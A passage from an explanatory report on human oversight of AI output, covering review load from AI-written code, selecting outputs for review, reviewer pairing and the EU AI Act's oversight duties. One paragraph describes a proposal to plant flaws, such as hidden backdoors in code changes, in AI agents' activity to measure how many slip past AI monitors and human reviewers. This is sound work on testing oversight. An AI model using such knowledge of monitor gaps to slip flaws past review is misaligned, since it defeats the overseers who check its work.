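Larger datasets exist for software, where contributors submit code changes as pull requests for others to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The increase per change is modest, so the number of changes may strain reviewers more than the extra rounds do. The paper also cites Duma and colleagues' finding that many AI-written pull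 requests receive no review.

Some projects have responded by asking more of people who submit code. Hora and Robbes, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners suggests that before reviewers invest their time, they want a limited change, reasons for it that fit the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who will answer questions and look after the code later. The survey recorded what people said they would do, so it can't show that such requirements lead reviewers to catch more errors. But a contributor who explains the change and shows how she tested it takes over part of the work of checking.

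### Which outputs to send for full review

When there is too much to review properly, an organisation has to choose between looking at everything briefly and looking at some of it closely. Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day for 300 outputs, and an error takes an average of five minutes to find. By the search formula from the cost model, she can expect these results:

| How she uses the day | Share of all errors caught |
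|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes on each of the 300 outputs | 21% |
| 6 minutes on each of 60 outputs chosen at random | 14% |
| 6 minutes on each of 60 outputs that contain 60% of the errors | 42% |

Reviewing a few outputs closely is worthwhile here only if the organisation can tell which ones are likely to be wrong. Closely reviewing a random selection works less well than quickly checking every output.

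*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how unstable such a selection can be. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. All eight had similar accuracy against human coders' labels, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then sent outputs for human review if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. This rule selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, depending on the version.

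With Yorke's default prompt, the rule selected 36% of the outputs, and her figures imply that these contained about two-thirds of the errors. When the prompt told the model to reason step by step, the selected outputs contained only about 2% of the errors. The software sometimes took the score from a point before the model gave its final answer, which may explain the failure. An organisation that changes its prompt should therefore test its selection rule again, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

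The EDPS points out that when reviewers check only a sample of outputs, people whose cases are not sampled may be harmed by mistakes that nobody notices, especially if the system works badly for a particular group. It recommends representative samples, with closer scrutiny of risky or low-confidence cases. In practice, this means fully reviewing the selected outputs and also checking a random sample of the rest.

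Seeded errors can test the selection of work for review and the review itself together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their AI agents' activity and report the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors send 80% of the flaws to the reviewers, who catch 70% of those, the whole process catches 56%, while a test of the reviewers alone would give 70%. The paper also proposes measuring how long it takes to flag, review and fix a problem, since a correct flag is of little use if it waits in a queue for a week.

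### Who should review

The evidence best supports choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, because the more experienced radiologists and programmers caught more errors. A reviewer's attitude towards AI is a weaker guide. People who dislike AI caught more wrong emissions figures but also wrongly flagged more correct ones, which suggests pairing them with people who like it.

The earlier example of the sceptic and the enthusiast gives an estimate of the benefit of such a pair. They were equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones (a d′ of 1) and differed only in how readily they flagged outputs. The table compares them with two reviewers who have the same d′ and a neutral criterion, assuming that all reviewers make mistakes independently.

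| | Catch rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral reviewer | 69% | 31% |
| Sceptic and enthusiast, either can flag | 91% | 54% |
| Two neutral reviewers, either can flag | 90% | 52% |
| Sceptic and enthusiast, both must flag | 46% | 9% |
| Two neutral reviewers, both must flag | 48% | 10% |

The mixed pair does about as well as the neutral pair. Nearly all of the difference between a pair and a single reviewer comes from having two people and from the rule for combining their answers. Mixing attitudes would help more if sceptics and enthusiasts noticed different kinds of error. An organisation could check whether they do by using seeded errors. Pairing people with different knowledge, such as an accountant and an engineer, seems more likely to bring different kinds of error to light.

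Two reviewers can work in parallel, without seeing each other's answers, or in sequence, with one checking the other's decision. EDPS notes that parallel review keeps the first judgement from biasing the second. In sequential review, the second reviewer is in the same position as someone reviewing AI output, because she sees a finished answer and has little reason to expect a mistake.

Good reviewers also need an employer who wants them to find errors. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated debt notices from 2016 to 2019. Staff could override the system, but managers set targets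 for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

### What the EU AI Act and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

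These duties cover high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not everyday drafting or coding. They do not apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires organisations to measure their reviewers' catch rate. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but this concerns the system's performance, not the reviewer's. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies other gaps, including a lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. A regulator could still argue that an organisation can't show its oversight is effective,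 as Article 14 requires, if it has never checked whether its overseers notice errors.

EDPS says its document is not a legal interpretation. It adapts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, replacing self-control with real freedom to override an output. It adds practical measures such as enough time for each review, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and regular external audits. It also recommends threat image projection as a model for keeping overseers alert. It calls for standard metrics to assess whether overseers detect and correct errors, but doesn't specify them.

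Yorke examined 37 UK and EU documents on the use of AI in public services and found that they leave important choices about measures and thresholds to organisations. A British government framework for testing AI comes closest to calling for measurement of how well people detect errors. It recommends testing whether non-technical users can identify made-up facts, bias and off-topic answers, which an organisation could do by planting such errors in AI output.

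Researchers in some fields that depend on human review rarely measure how well it works. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in investigations that use public information. It found only one directly relevant test, in which ten experts accepted fake reports about cyber threats as genuine as often as they accepted real ones. That implies a d′ of about zero, although ten people are too few to show how well experts do in general.
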